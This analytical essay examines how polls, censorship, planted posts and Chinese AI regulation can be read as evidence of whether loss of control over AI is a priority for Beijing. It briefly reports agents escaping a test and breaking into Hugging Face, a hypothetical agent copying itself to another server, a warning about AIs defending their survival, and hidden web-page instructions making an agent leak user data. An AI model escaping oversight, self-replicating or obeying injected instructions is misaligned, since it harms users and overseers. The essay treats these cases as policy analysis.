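The most useful finding about priorities is that editors who cut a criticism of the Party still told a large audience that machines might take over. They evidently did not regard loss of control as a forbidden subject, at least when a foreigner raised it.

### Optimism and fear in the same poll

Polls reach people who never post about AI. Each year the pollster Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents said yes, the highest share of any country polled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the Chinese figure had risen nine points by 2025, to above 85 per cent. The US figure was below 45 per cent. Ipsos gave Stanford the 2025 Chinese figure separately, so it may not appear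 in the company's own reports.

Chinese respondents were also optimistic about AI's economic effects. Ipsos (2026) found that 77 per cent of them expected more use of AI to improve the economy, ahead of India at 65 per cent. Chinese respondents to the 2025 poll were more hopeful than Americans and Europeans about AI's effect on the job market and their own work.

Chinese people are far more likely than Americans to call AI beneficial, but about as likely to see a risk to their own jobs. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about half of adult internet users in both countries agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about two-thirds in South Korea and India.

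An essay in the American magazine Asterisk offers an explanation based on the 1990s, when the state closed or restructured unprofitable factories. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs, many of them in the north-east. They also lost the housing, medical care and childcare their employers had provided. At the same time, factories in the Pearl River Delta, in the south, were making other people rich. Many people concluded that nobody could stop such changes and that those who failed to adapt would have only themselves to blame.

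The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. According to Asterisk, that opportunity was English in the early 2000s, coding in the late 2010s and is now AI. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, despite repeated state warnings about its security. People who tell pollsters that AI is useful, important and welcome may therefore do so because they fear being left behind or because they like it.

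The argument fits the polls well. Asterisk cites figures in which 95 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs, so many people must have held both views. The argument also shows a weakness in the Ipsos question, which asks about products and services in general. People can approve of an app that saves time while fearing what AI will do to their employer.

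Other results fit less well with the idea that fear explains most of the optimism. Ipsos asks separately whether AI makes people excited and whether it makes them nervous. In Stanford HAI's chart of the answers, China and Indonesia have the highest levels of excitement, with nervousness below 50 per cent. If fear were the main explanation, more Chinese respondents should have said they were nervous, unless they were nervous about their rivals and not about AI products. A fairer test would compare answers from the north-east with answers from the Pearl River Delta, since the two regions experienced the 1990s so differently.

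### What students at two universities feared

These polls reveal little about views on catastrophe, which makes a survey of Chinese students especially useful. Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, about half from each, in April 2024 and reported the results in *Survey*, an article published by the Jamestown Foundation. They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students. Many of these students will hold influential positions, but their views can't be taken as those of the whole country.

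The students were asked to rank seven risks from AI. The order depends on whether one counts only first choices or combines all the rankings:

| Place | First choices only | All rankings combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surveillance or loss of privacy | Surveillance or loss of privacy |
| 2 | Existential risk | Misinformation |
| 3 | Misinformation | Existential risk |
| 4 | Unequal wealth | Political tension |
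| 5 | Political tension | Unequal wealth |
| 6 | Bias | Bias |
| 7 | Welfare of AI systems | Welfare of AI systems |

Existential risk did better on first choices than on all rankings combined, which suggests that a minority worried about it a great deal and others hardly at all. Unemployment was not one of the seven options, so the ranking is not evidence for or against the growing concern about job losses among the policy insiders Sheehan questioned.

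The students seemed much less alarmed in other answers. Only 17.3 per cent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.7 per cent disagreed. They ranked AI with the wrong goals as the least likely of five causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a similar poll. The students probably placed existential risk high in the other list because extinction would be so bad, and gave these less alarmed answers because they thought it unlikely. Chinese think-tank researchers similarly rated loss of control as a very severe but remote risk.

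Students supported regulation much more than a pause in development. While 85.3 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, only 35.2 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large systems, and 43.3 per cent opposed one. A 2023 poll by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence had found a similar split in a Chinese sample, with 27.4 per cent supporting a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 90.8 per cent wanting compulsory ethics and safety rules for large models used in social services. In American polls, 51 to 61 per cent supported a pause.

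Students had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid, so some may have given answers they thought the authorities would like. Corvino and Li point out that the students' support for regulation matches government policy, as does the view of the 60.7 per cent who doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The students' top worry, surveillance, is some reassurance, because the subject is sensitive in China and a respondent trying only to please officials had six safer choices. Some students, though, may have been thinking of surveillance by companies and not by the state.

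### The Wuhan robotaxis

In 2022, Wuhan gave Baidu permission to run taxis without a safety driver. Sun, Jing and colleagues date the start of large-scale commercial service to May 2024 in *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*. A ten-kilometre trip cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan for an ordinary ride-hailing car, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. Drivers were already struggling because too many people had entered the trade.

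In late June, a Wuhan taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common expression for taking away someone's living. The letter dealt mostly with ride-hailing apps, but online users focused on the passages about robotaxis. On 7 July, a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was crossing illegally and was not seriously hurt. Video of the accident spread within hours, and the argument about jobs became national.

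Officials first tried to calm people down. Wuhan's transport bureau said the local taxi industry was "relatively stable" and that Baidu had 400 robotaxis in the city, not the 1,000 that people were claiming online. In mid-July, MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024) noted that Beijing had taken no public position. But in the state-run China Daily, Li's *Solutions to be searched as robotaxis gain in popularity* (2024) discussed economic worries as well as safety, and described a robotaxi that held up traffic because an empty plastic bag lay in front of it. In August, Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reported that Wuhan's drivers were still worried about their earnings.

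Policy insiders told Sheehan that this argument changed official thinking. One also told him that drivers had organised a kind of strike, repeatedly booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working. Sheehan found no trace of this online. It may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence, though he thinks such thorough removal would be unusual. He still takes the story seriously because a short argument on social media seems too minor to have had such a large effect, while collective action over economic grievances reliably gets the Party's attention.

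Later policy is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. In August 2025, thirteen months after the accident, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan called for "employment risk assessments" of AI applications (人工智能应用就业风险评估). A national standard with non-binding guidance on these assessments followed within months. In January 2026, the human resources ministry promised a document on AI's effect on employment. None of these measures was aimed at taxi drivers in particular, and a general fear of unemployment would have produced much the same policies. Wages and hiring had been weak since the Covid lockdowns ended. Sheehan also reports a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng had become worried about AI and jobs and had commissioned a study.

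The public anger and the city's hurried reply are well documented. The evidence for an effect on national policy consists of a few people's recollections, passed on by one researcher, and includes no official text that names Wuhan. The dispute probably helped move jobs up the list of official concerns, but it is impossible to say by how much, or whether the posts, the rumoured strike or the weak job market mattered most.

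By 2026, officials were worried about public anxiety over AI as well as its effect on jobs. In March, People's Daily published a commentary arguing that AI was not taking people's jobs. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, ran an article on the OpenClaw craze under a headline calling for both AI and "technological anxiety" to be controllable. It asked online platforms to stop promoting posts that tell people they will be left behind. If platforms comply, fear about jobs will be less visible on Weibo, whether or not people are less worried.

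## What censored text can and cannot show about intentions

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China began a two-month campaign against online posts that stir up "negative emotions". Its targets included claims that hard work is useless and studying is pointless, and self-styled experts who make people anxious about work to sell them courses. A post saying that AI has made a university degree worthless comes close to both descriptions. A researcher who collected Weibo posts that autumn would probably have found fewer gloomy posts than people had written, and could not have known whether users were content or their complaints had been deleted.

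Censors remove some posts from Weibo, and people who expect censorship never write others. Researchers want to use censored collections like this to learn what top leaders want and plan, as distinct from what officials publish in their name. There is some unusually careful research on how Chinese censorship works, but the main experiments predate ChatGPT and did not deal with AI.

### What deletion does to a count

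Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 1,000 posts about AI, 100 of them critical, and that censors delete 60 per cent of the critical posts and 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Written | Deleted | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical posts | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Other posts | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 105 | 895 |
| Critical share | 10% | | 4.5% |

After the deletions, criticism looks less than half as common as it was. Comparing two years can be even more misleading. If 200 of the next year's 1,000 posts are critical and the censors respond by deleting 85 per cent of those and 40 of the others, 30 critical posts survive among 790, or 3.8 per cent. A researcher's chart would show criticism falling even though it had doubled.

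Anyone who knew the deletion rates could recover the original numbers, 100 and 900, by dividing 40 by 0.4 and 855 by 0.95. To learn the rates, someone has to copy the posts before the censors delete them. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, did this on 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts as they appeared and checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. Of the more than 11 million posts they collected and analysed, about 13 per cent disappeared, most within a day.

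Political sensitivity explained little of what censors deleted. The researchers had sorted 85 topics in advance into high, medium and low sensitivity, and censors removed 24, 17 and 16 per cent of the posts in those groups, respectively. Deletion depended more on whether a sudden burst of posts concerned an event that could bring people together offline. The deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times during bursts about protests and similar events, and one point lower during bursts about government policy. Censors removed posts that supported the government along with those that attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, they even removed rumours that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation, which had no political content but had sent crowds to the shops.

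King and colleagues concluded that censors tolerate harsh criticism but act against collective action, and that this pattern seems to "clearly expose government intent". If the pattern holds for AI, censors would probably leave up a post predicting that superintelligence will wipe out humanity, because it gives nobody a reason to gather, but might delete one about drivers blocking robotaxis. The surviving posts would then overstate abstract fear of AI compared with organised anger over jobs, although organised anger is much more likely to worry the Party. This kind of censorship is one possible reason Matt Sheehan found no online trace of the Wuhan taxi drivers' rumoured strike.

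Even copying posts quickly misses those that never appeared. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) describes an experiment to measure these, in which the researchers wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 social media sites. Some posts were about protests and others about ordinary policy, and the posts on each event included both support for the government and criticism of it. The researchers assigned posts to accounts at random so that any difference in treatment had to come from the content.

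Automatic filters held back 40 per cent of the posts for review, and 63 per cent of those never appeared. About a quarter of everything the researchers submitted was therefore blocked before an outsider could copy it. The posts were all on politically charged subjects, so the loss among ordinary posts about chatbots is presumably smaller. A researcher can't correct for the loss by assuming that the missing posts were critical, because the filters relied on crude lists of keywords and, if anything, held back slightly more posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it.

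The experiment supported the earlier theory. Sites were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to censor posts about protests or known protest organisers than posts about other current events. They censored praise and criticism at about the same rate.

### How much criticism the censors allow

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, think the theory goes too far. They found that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, in which the state had invited criticism of a proposed policy. Censors have little reason to delete criticism that their superiors invited, and counting those posts with other criticism makes censors look more tolerant than they are. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, they recommended a more conservative version of the claim. This matters for AI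 because Chinese regulators often publish draft AI rules for comment. A wave of critical posts after a draft on chatbots may show that the regulator wanted to hear objections, but little about how it treats criticism at other times.

Censorship also depends on what people criticise. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, tested about 60 media professionals and found them inclined to block challenges to the Party's leading role and to tolerate complaints about poor public services. When one text did both, they were far more likely to censor it. Censors are therefore likely to leave up most complaints that the government has done too little to retrain workers displaced by AI, and to remove most complaints that the Party uses AI to watch its opponents. That may be one reason why surveillance or loss of privacy came first among the fears of students at two Beijing universities but was not among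 the six most discussed topics on Weibo, though the students also differ from Weibo users in many other ways.

Deletion patterns are hard to trace to particular leaders because most of the deleting is done by employees of internet companies, whom the authorities can punish for leaving up the wrong post. When King and colleagues set up their own Chinese social media site to study the software, they found many filtering methods and great uncertainty about what the rules required. They acknowledge that they have no evidence whether any person or committee designed the pattern they found. A platform that removes posts about AI and layoffs may be following an order, or its managers may be guessing what the regulator would dislike.

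Newspapers work differently because officials can give them instructions before an article is published. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that over the years officials banned fewer reports and guided more of them. An official may therefore have shaped the wording of an article about AI risk, or ordered that it be written. A search for deleted articles would not reveal this influence, because nothing was deleted.

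### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Researchers cannot recover posts that nobody wrote, but they can estimate how many people hide their views. The usual tool is the list experiment. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same three statements and a sensitive one, such as "I worry that officials will use AI to watch me". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.0, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has had to admit it. Researchers then ask another group directly whether they agree with the sensitive statement, and use the difference between the two percentages to estimate how many people hide their view.

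Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018) found a gap of 16 to 22 percentage points between direct and list answers when the question was about the Party. The gap was widest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. In two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, roughly 95 per cent said they supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, while the list version put support at 65 to 70 per cent. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* also found that people overreport their trust in government, although a majority still trusted the central authorities. The estimates vary with the sample and with the harmless statements on the list, and respondents who suspect that the survey firm is watching may not trust the list either.

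*In Search of Self-Censorship* compares how often people in different countries refuse to answer questions about their system of government. People in many authoritarian countries refuse no more often than people in democracies, which suggests that the questions are less frightening than outsiders suppose. But self-censorship was higher in countries where nobody can compete in elections for the top office, and China is such a country. Refusing to answer can also look suspicious, so a nervous person might say "satisfied" instead.

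The polls on AI used direct questions. A correction of 25 or 30 points would probably be excessive for a question about whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, since people risk little by saying they dislike a chatbot. Answers about whether the government should regulate AI or join a worldwide pause deserve more suspicion because those questions are closer to official policy.

People also have reasons to stay quiet that do not involve the state. In *Reputational Self-Censorship*, Chen studied political discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and argues that users withhold their views because other users may turn against them. Many people in the Zhihu thread about "AI 2027" objected to the portrayal of China as a villain, so anyone who found the portrayal fair had a reason to say nothing, even if moderators would have allowed the comment.

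Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that prominent experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but have considerable freedom until the leadership settles on a view. Statements made before then are therefore better evidence of what a scientist thinks. A physicist or engineer who warned of losing control of AI in 2021 had no slogan from Xi to follow. If the warnings began in August 2026, a month after Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", the scientist may believe them or may only be following Xi.

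Commercial interest can have the same effect as political pressure. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned for years about unreliable and uncontrollable systems. As Logogram points out, he is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI.

### Posts that officials plant and phrases they repeat

Besides the censors who remove posts, China has officials who write them. In 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of under half a million people in Jiangxi province. The emails included reports from government workers who had posted comments online while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call them the "50-cent party", after a rumoured payment per post.

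King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of these posts. They estimated that people in the whole district wrote about 154,000 in a year, then scaled this up by the number of internet users, first to the province and then to the country, to get 448 million a year. By their estimate, more than half of these were on government websites, and about one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated.

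The national total is based on the assumption that one district is typical, and other agencies, such as the police, may run operations of their own. The researchers checked whether they could recognise the posters elsewhere by writing to accounts they suspected and asking, in friendly terms, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of known posters from the leaked emails and 19 per cent of ordinary users.

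In a sample of planted posts from counties across China, 64 per cent were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and inspiring quotations, and only 4 per cent were argumentative praise or criticism. King and colleagues infer that the aim is to change the subject when people might otherwise organise. If propaganda offices still work this way, planted posts would make Chinese opinion about AI look slightly more cheerful than it is and would hardly ever exaggerate fear of it. At one post in 178, they are too few to explain the optimism that pollsters find, and polls don't sample posts anyway. However, the researchers thought that a large proportion of comments on government websites were fabricated. A language model could now write planted posts far more cheaply than a district official could in 2013, so they may be more common than one in 178.

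The emails also show how quickly officials react to a leader. In February 2014 Xi told officials to guide online opinion better. Zhanggong's posters had been opening an average of 7.7 accounts a month, and that month they opened 156. Such a burst is easy to mistake for many people changing their minds. The same habit, biaotai, made the phrase about integrating development and security multiply in the newspapers after 2019. Dozens of articles repeating "always under human control" after Xi's Shanghai speech would show that editors had read it, but would add very little to the speech as evidence of what Xi thinks.

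### Texts written for foreigners

Chinese leaders have addressed much of what they say about human control of AI to foreign audiences, which gives some reason to suspect that the whole subject exists to impress foreigners. Logogram thinks this unlikely for scientists, because most of the statements it collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many were speeches at events in China with no foreign audience and no English publicity. Logogram does think that some experts talk about AI safety to join a global circle of farsighted thinkers, and it suspects this motive most in those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

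This evidence does not rule out that officials are also trying to please foreigners, because an official can address domestic and foreign audiences at once. Rebecca Arcesati noted in the DigiChina forum that Xi's most substantive remarks on AI before July 2026 came from Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. Foreigners therefore get only a condensed account of the remarks least likely to have been made for their benefit. Fuller versions sometimes appear later, as one did in June 2026, but only when the Party's editors choose to release them.

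A statement made to a foreign audience can still be evidence of intentions. If a government tells a hundred others that it will keep AI under human control, they can quote that promise back to it. But the promise commits China to little if it includes no test that China could fail.

### Quotes found by looking for them

A compilation can mislead even when every line in it is accurate. Wasil and Durgin's 2024 collection of warnings could easily give readers the impression that Chinese experts agree about extreme risks, but it was unlikely to include people who thought the danger remote or silly.

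Wasil and Durgin include an entry from Fang Binxing, whom they introduce as the head of a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University. Fang wrote in 2020 that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight human beings and bring disaster. He is better known in China as the architect of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Students threw shoes at him in 2011, and King and colleagues list the incident among the most heavily censored events in their data. Fang's warning about AI may well be sincere, but his career is a reason to hesitate before treating worry about runaway machines as a sign of liberal views, or assuming that he means the same thing by "control" as a researcher in California does.

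One person's statements can also support opposite conclusions. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a 2025 interview he still credited that letter with delaying GPT-5, but said the right response to risk was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. An analyst could accurately cite his signature as Chinese support for a slowdown, or his remark about the spear as Chinese enthusiasm for speed.

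A third example is a 2022 speech in which Zhang Bo said that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that their makers cannot explain or reliably steer, though the quote would look like a valuable find to anyone searching for 失控. At the time, he dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons and worried more about fraud with deepfakes.

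A researcher can collect quotations more fairly by choosing the speakers first and then reading everything they said in a set period, including speeches that never mention AI's dangers. Few people do this, because it means reading many pages that contain nothing to quote.

### Language models as coders

The largest study of Weibo posts about AI used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to label them. Chinese rules require AI services to avoid content that violates "core socialist values", so a Chinese-made model might refuse to label a sensitive post, or might label an attack on the government as neutral. Nothing published about the study suggests that this happened. Lai and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. This makes the work easier to repeat, but a biased model would still make the same mistakes each time.

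The model placed 152,485 posts under a topic, but gave no valid attitude label to 1,402 of them, or less than 1 per cent. Some of these may be refusals. A greater concern is that the model may have softened its labels for politically sensitive posts. The hand check of 200 posts may have missed this, because the platform had removed so many sensitive posts that the sample probably included few. The study's list of limitations covers search terms, platform users and news events, but not censorship.

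In the invented example above, deletion cut the critical share from 10 to 4.5 per cent. If the model then mislabelled one in ten of the surviving critical posts as neutral, the share would fall further, to 4.0 per cent. Bias in the coding matters less here than bias in the collection, although both errors lower the critical share.

Switching to an American model would not remove the problem, because it will have been trained on a great deal of English writing about AI takeover and may interpret a vague complaint about machines as a hint of takeover. Researchers can test for both biases by giving the same sensitive posts to a Chinese model, a foreign model and human readers, and reporting where their interpretations differ.

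### When reading propaganda has worked

Intelligence services have faced harder versions of these problems. During the Second World War, American analysts tried to infer from German broadcasts what Nazi leaders knew and planned. Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND, later compared their conclusions with captured German records in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959). About four in five of the conclusions he could check were right.

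George found that the analysts had done much of their best work by asking why a propagandist with known aims would say a particular thing at a particular moment, rather than by counting words. They took even a single new theme seriously. British analysts reasoned this way about the "retaliation" weapons that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, promised the German public. They assumed he would not raise hopes at home that he expected to disappoint, and concluded that the weapons were real. The first flying bombs fell on London in June 1944.

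Goebbels's promise is a good example of a costly signal, a statement or act that a government would be unlikely to make unless it meant it, because doing so could harm the government. But the wartime analysts' track record may not transfer well to AI. They were asking about weapons and offensives, and could check their answers against events within months. Whether Xi fears machines that people can't switch off is a question about his state of mind, and there is no date by which we will know the answer. George could score only the wartime conclusions for which German records survived, and researchers don't have the Politburo's files.

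*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller, examines Chinese warnings of military action. Before China fought in Korea, India and Vietnam, its warnings came from increasingly senior speakers and used increasingly severe set phrases, up to wordings such as "do not say we did not warn you". A foreign reader who knew the order could tell a routine complaint from a serious threat. But China has fought too few wars for anyone to calculate how reliably such warnings predict one, and threats that lead to nothing are easier to forget than those that lead to war.

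The same method of ranking applies to AI. A Qiushi essay of uncertain authorship, like the one that warned of human extinction, ranks well below a Central Committee decision. But the military phrases acquired their meaning over decades of use, with consequences that everyone could observe. The Party has hardly ever said "forestall loss of control", so nobody yet knows what it does after saying it.

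In *Reading China* (2018), Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong trained a program on several years of People's Daily articles to predict which ones the editors would put on the front page, then tested it on the next quarter's issues. If its predictions suddenly got worse, the editors' priorities had probably changed. The resulting index begins in 1951 and reflects major policy changes such as the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978.

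The method avoids several of the traps described above because censorship and repetition are part of what it measures. When editors all obey a new instruction, the program fails, and that failure is how it detects the instruction. However, its successes have been with upheavals that affected the whole newspaper and were already known to its designers. There have been too few cases to estimate a success rate, and a shift in how the Party regards one danger of one technology would probably not change the front page enough to register. The index also does not show why priorities changed.

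### How far one text should move an estimate

All of this evidence is uncertain, so it helps to ask how much a given text should change an analyst's mind. The answer depends on how much more likely the text would be if the belief were true than if it were false. In the form of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the text if the belief is true / chance of the text if it is false)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that loss of control is a top priority for China's leaders. The odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. A theory journal then publishes an alarming essay, and the analyst judges such an essay twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. The odds double to 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent. If the government instead issues a binding rule, which the analyst judges eight times as likely if the belief is true, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.43 and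 the probability to 77 per cent.

| New evidence (all numbers invented) | Times as likely if the belief is true | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming essay | 2 | 46% |
| A binding rule | 8 | 77% |
| Five essays that repeat one instruction | 2 | 46% |
| The same five, wrongly treated as independent | 32 | 93% |
| A year of silence | 0.67 | 22% |

An essay on AI risk is weak evidence of official concern because its editors had other reasons to publish it, such as strengthening China's case for a larger role in global governance. A rule is stronger evidence because it costs companies money and slows their products, and governments seldom accept those effects for show. Five essays that all follow from a single instruction are no stronger evidence than one. An analyst who doubles the odds of official concern for each essay would go from doubt to near certainty because of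 one decision.

Public silence only slightly lowers the estimated probability that loss of control is a top priority, because leaders may still be arguing about it in internal papers. The table uses a 60 per cent chance that they would say nothing in public for a year if it were a top priority, and a 90 per cent chance if it weren't.

The conclusion depends on the starting estimate as well as the evidence. An analyst who starts at 10 per cent reaches only 18 per cent after the essay and 47 per cent after the rule, so two careful people can read the same documents and still disagree. They may also disagree about the multiplier. If the rule makes companies test chatbots for political content as well as for attempts to evade control, a government that cared mainly about censorship could easily have written it. The rule might then be only three times as likely if loss of control were a top priority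 as if it were not, which would raise the estimate from 30 per cent to 56 per cent.

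## Whether China's rules match its words

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it and pass a test of its output. As of early December 2026, no binding rule sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading shutdown. Judging by its binding rules, the state puts controlling information far ahead of preventing loss of control over AI. This may change, because Chinese policy often starts with vague wording and reaches binding rules years later.

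### Four risks, four timetables

| Risk | First official mention | Guidance and steps in between | Binding rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content from chatbots | April 2023 (draft rules) | None before the rule; detailed requirements in 2024 and a national standard in 2025 | August 2023 | Four months |
| Labelling of AI output | 2021 | Rules on deepfakes, 2022 | March 2025 | About four years |
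| Job losses | July 2017 (cabinet's AI plan) | Call for employment risk assessments, August 2025; State Council opinions, October 2026 | None aimed at employers | Over nine years so far |
| Loss of control | 2021 (human control of AI) or February 2024 (models that copy themselves) | AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024 | None | About five years so far, or almost three |

Illegal content went through the stages in reverse, with binding rules first and guidance on how to comply later. The internet regulator, the CAC, published draft rules a little over four months after ChatGPT's release, and the final rules took effect in August 2023. The speed is a little misleading, since the CAC had policed online speech for years and already written rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

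Job losses show that slow rulemaking does not prove low priority. Policy insiders ranked jobs second among AI risks in early 2026, but employers still face no binding rule on the subject, which the State Council first raised in 2017. A regulator can order a company to block an answer or attach a label and check compliance the next day, whereas governments mostly deal with unemployment through retraining, public spending and pressure on local officials. The State Council's October 2026 opinions on employment fit that pattern, because such opinions instruct ministries and local governments.

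Whether China is late to regulate loss of control, compared with labelling, depends on the starting date. The science ministry's expert committee wrote in 2021 that humans must keep control of AI, and the time since then is already longer than labelling took. But the committee was stating a general principle. In February 2024, TC260 first told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and counting from that date, rules on loss of control are not yet late.

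### The test before launch

The 2023 rules cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, providers' main duties are to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch, and to show that the models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, treat customers fairly, respect individuals' rights, and are transparent and reliable enough.

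A 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives the criteria for that assessment. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended, so companies are not legally required to follow it, but a company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy the regulator in some other way. The 31 risks it lists fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. None of these headings is about weapons or loss of control.

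The standard requires at least 2,000 test questions. If a company spread them evenly, each risk would get about 65. A model that gives a forbidden answer one time in ten would have a 0.1 per cent chance of answering all 65 without giving one (0.9 to the power of 65). A model that does something dangerous one time in a hundred would have a 52 per cent chance of getting through without doing it. The test is therefore a reasonable way to catch a chatbot that often says the wrong thing about politics, but a poor way to find a rare act that would matter even if it happened once.

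A content test is over once the model refuses to answer, but someone testing for dangerous capabilities needs to know what the model could do if an attacker got past the refusal or if the model were trying to hide something.

The assessment also comes too late for some of the incidents that worry safety researchers, because it applies when a company offers a service to the public. In a Science article summarised by AI Safety in China, the lead drafters of China's two model AI laws and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek explained that the rules exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They thought this helped innovation but suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models because of the extreme risks of misuse. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test, a stage at which a Chinese laboratory would not yet have had to register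 anything.

### Emergency plans and the Cybersecurity Law

Chinese officials have done a good deal on AI emergency response, which Xi Jinping called for in April 2025. The National Emergency Response Plan, published that February, had already listed AI incidents among areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September, TC260 issued practice guidelines for companies that run generative AI services, first drafted in December 2024. The guidelines recommend that companies set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models in real time, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators.

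The guidelines cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. They grade incidents at four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second. TC260 mentions AI-driven cyberattacks briefly and does not mention loss of control.

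Suppose an AI agent copied itself to another company's server without permission, and engineers deleted the copy before it did anything. The guidelines would probably class this as a cyberattack. It would get the lowest grade because the grades measure damage already done, and no data was lost, no business was interrupted and nobody was hurt. That method suits floods and data leaks, but many safety researchers would consider this incident one of the most important events of the year. AI Safety in China still argues that companies and regulators will gain skills and reporting channels that they could later use for graver risks.

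On 28 October 2025, the national legislature added Article 20, which covers AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. The article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and it commits the state to funding research, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risk. Although the law is binding, the article places no new duties on AI developers or other companies. It is some evidence that lawmakers think AI risk belongs in national law, and regulators can cite it when they write their own rules.

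### Agents in 2026

The best recent example of Chinese officials reacting to a new danger is their response to AI agents. The agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China early in 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the software's nickname. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. These responses all came within about two months, according to AI Safety in China.

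Most of this concerned ordinary computer security and resulted in warnings and drafts. The opinions on AI agents that officials issued later in the year are a type of document that usually guides industry and carries no penalties. The response was probably fast more because users were already installing the software on their own computers than because of any new theory of loss of control.

Official testers have gone further than the rule-makers. On 10 February CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, released a new version of its safety benchmark for AI models. It added "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Less than three months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control below data leaks. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and AI Safety in China could not tell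 when the rest would begin. In 2025 CAICT had published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models.

TC260 has also set up its first working group dedicated to AI safety. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and one of the deputies comes from a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's opening meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced AI. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included the safety of agents, protective filters and personal data but did not name loss of control.

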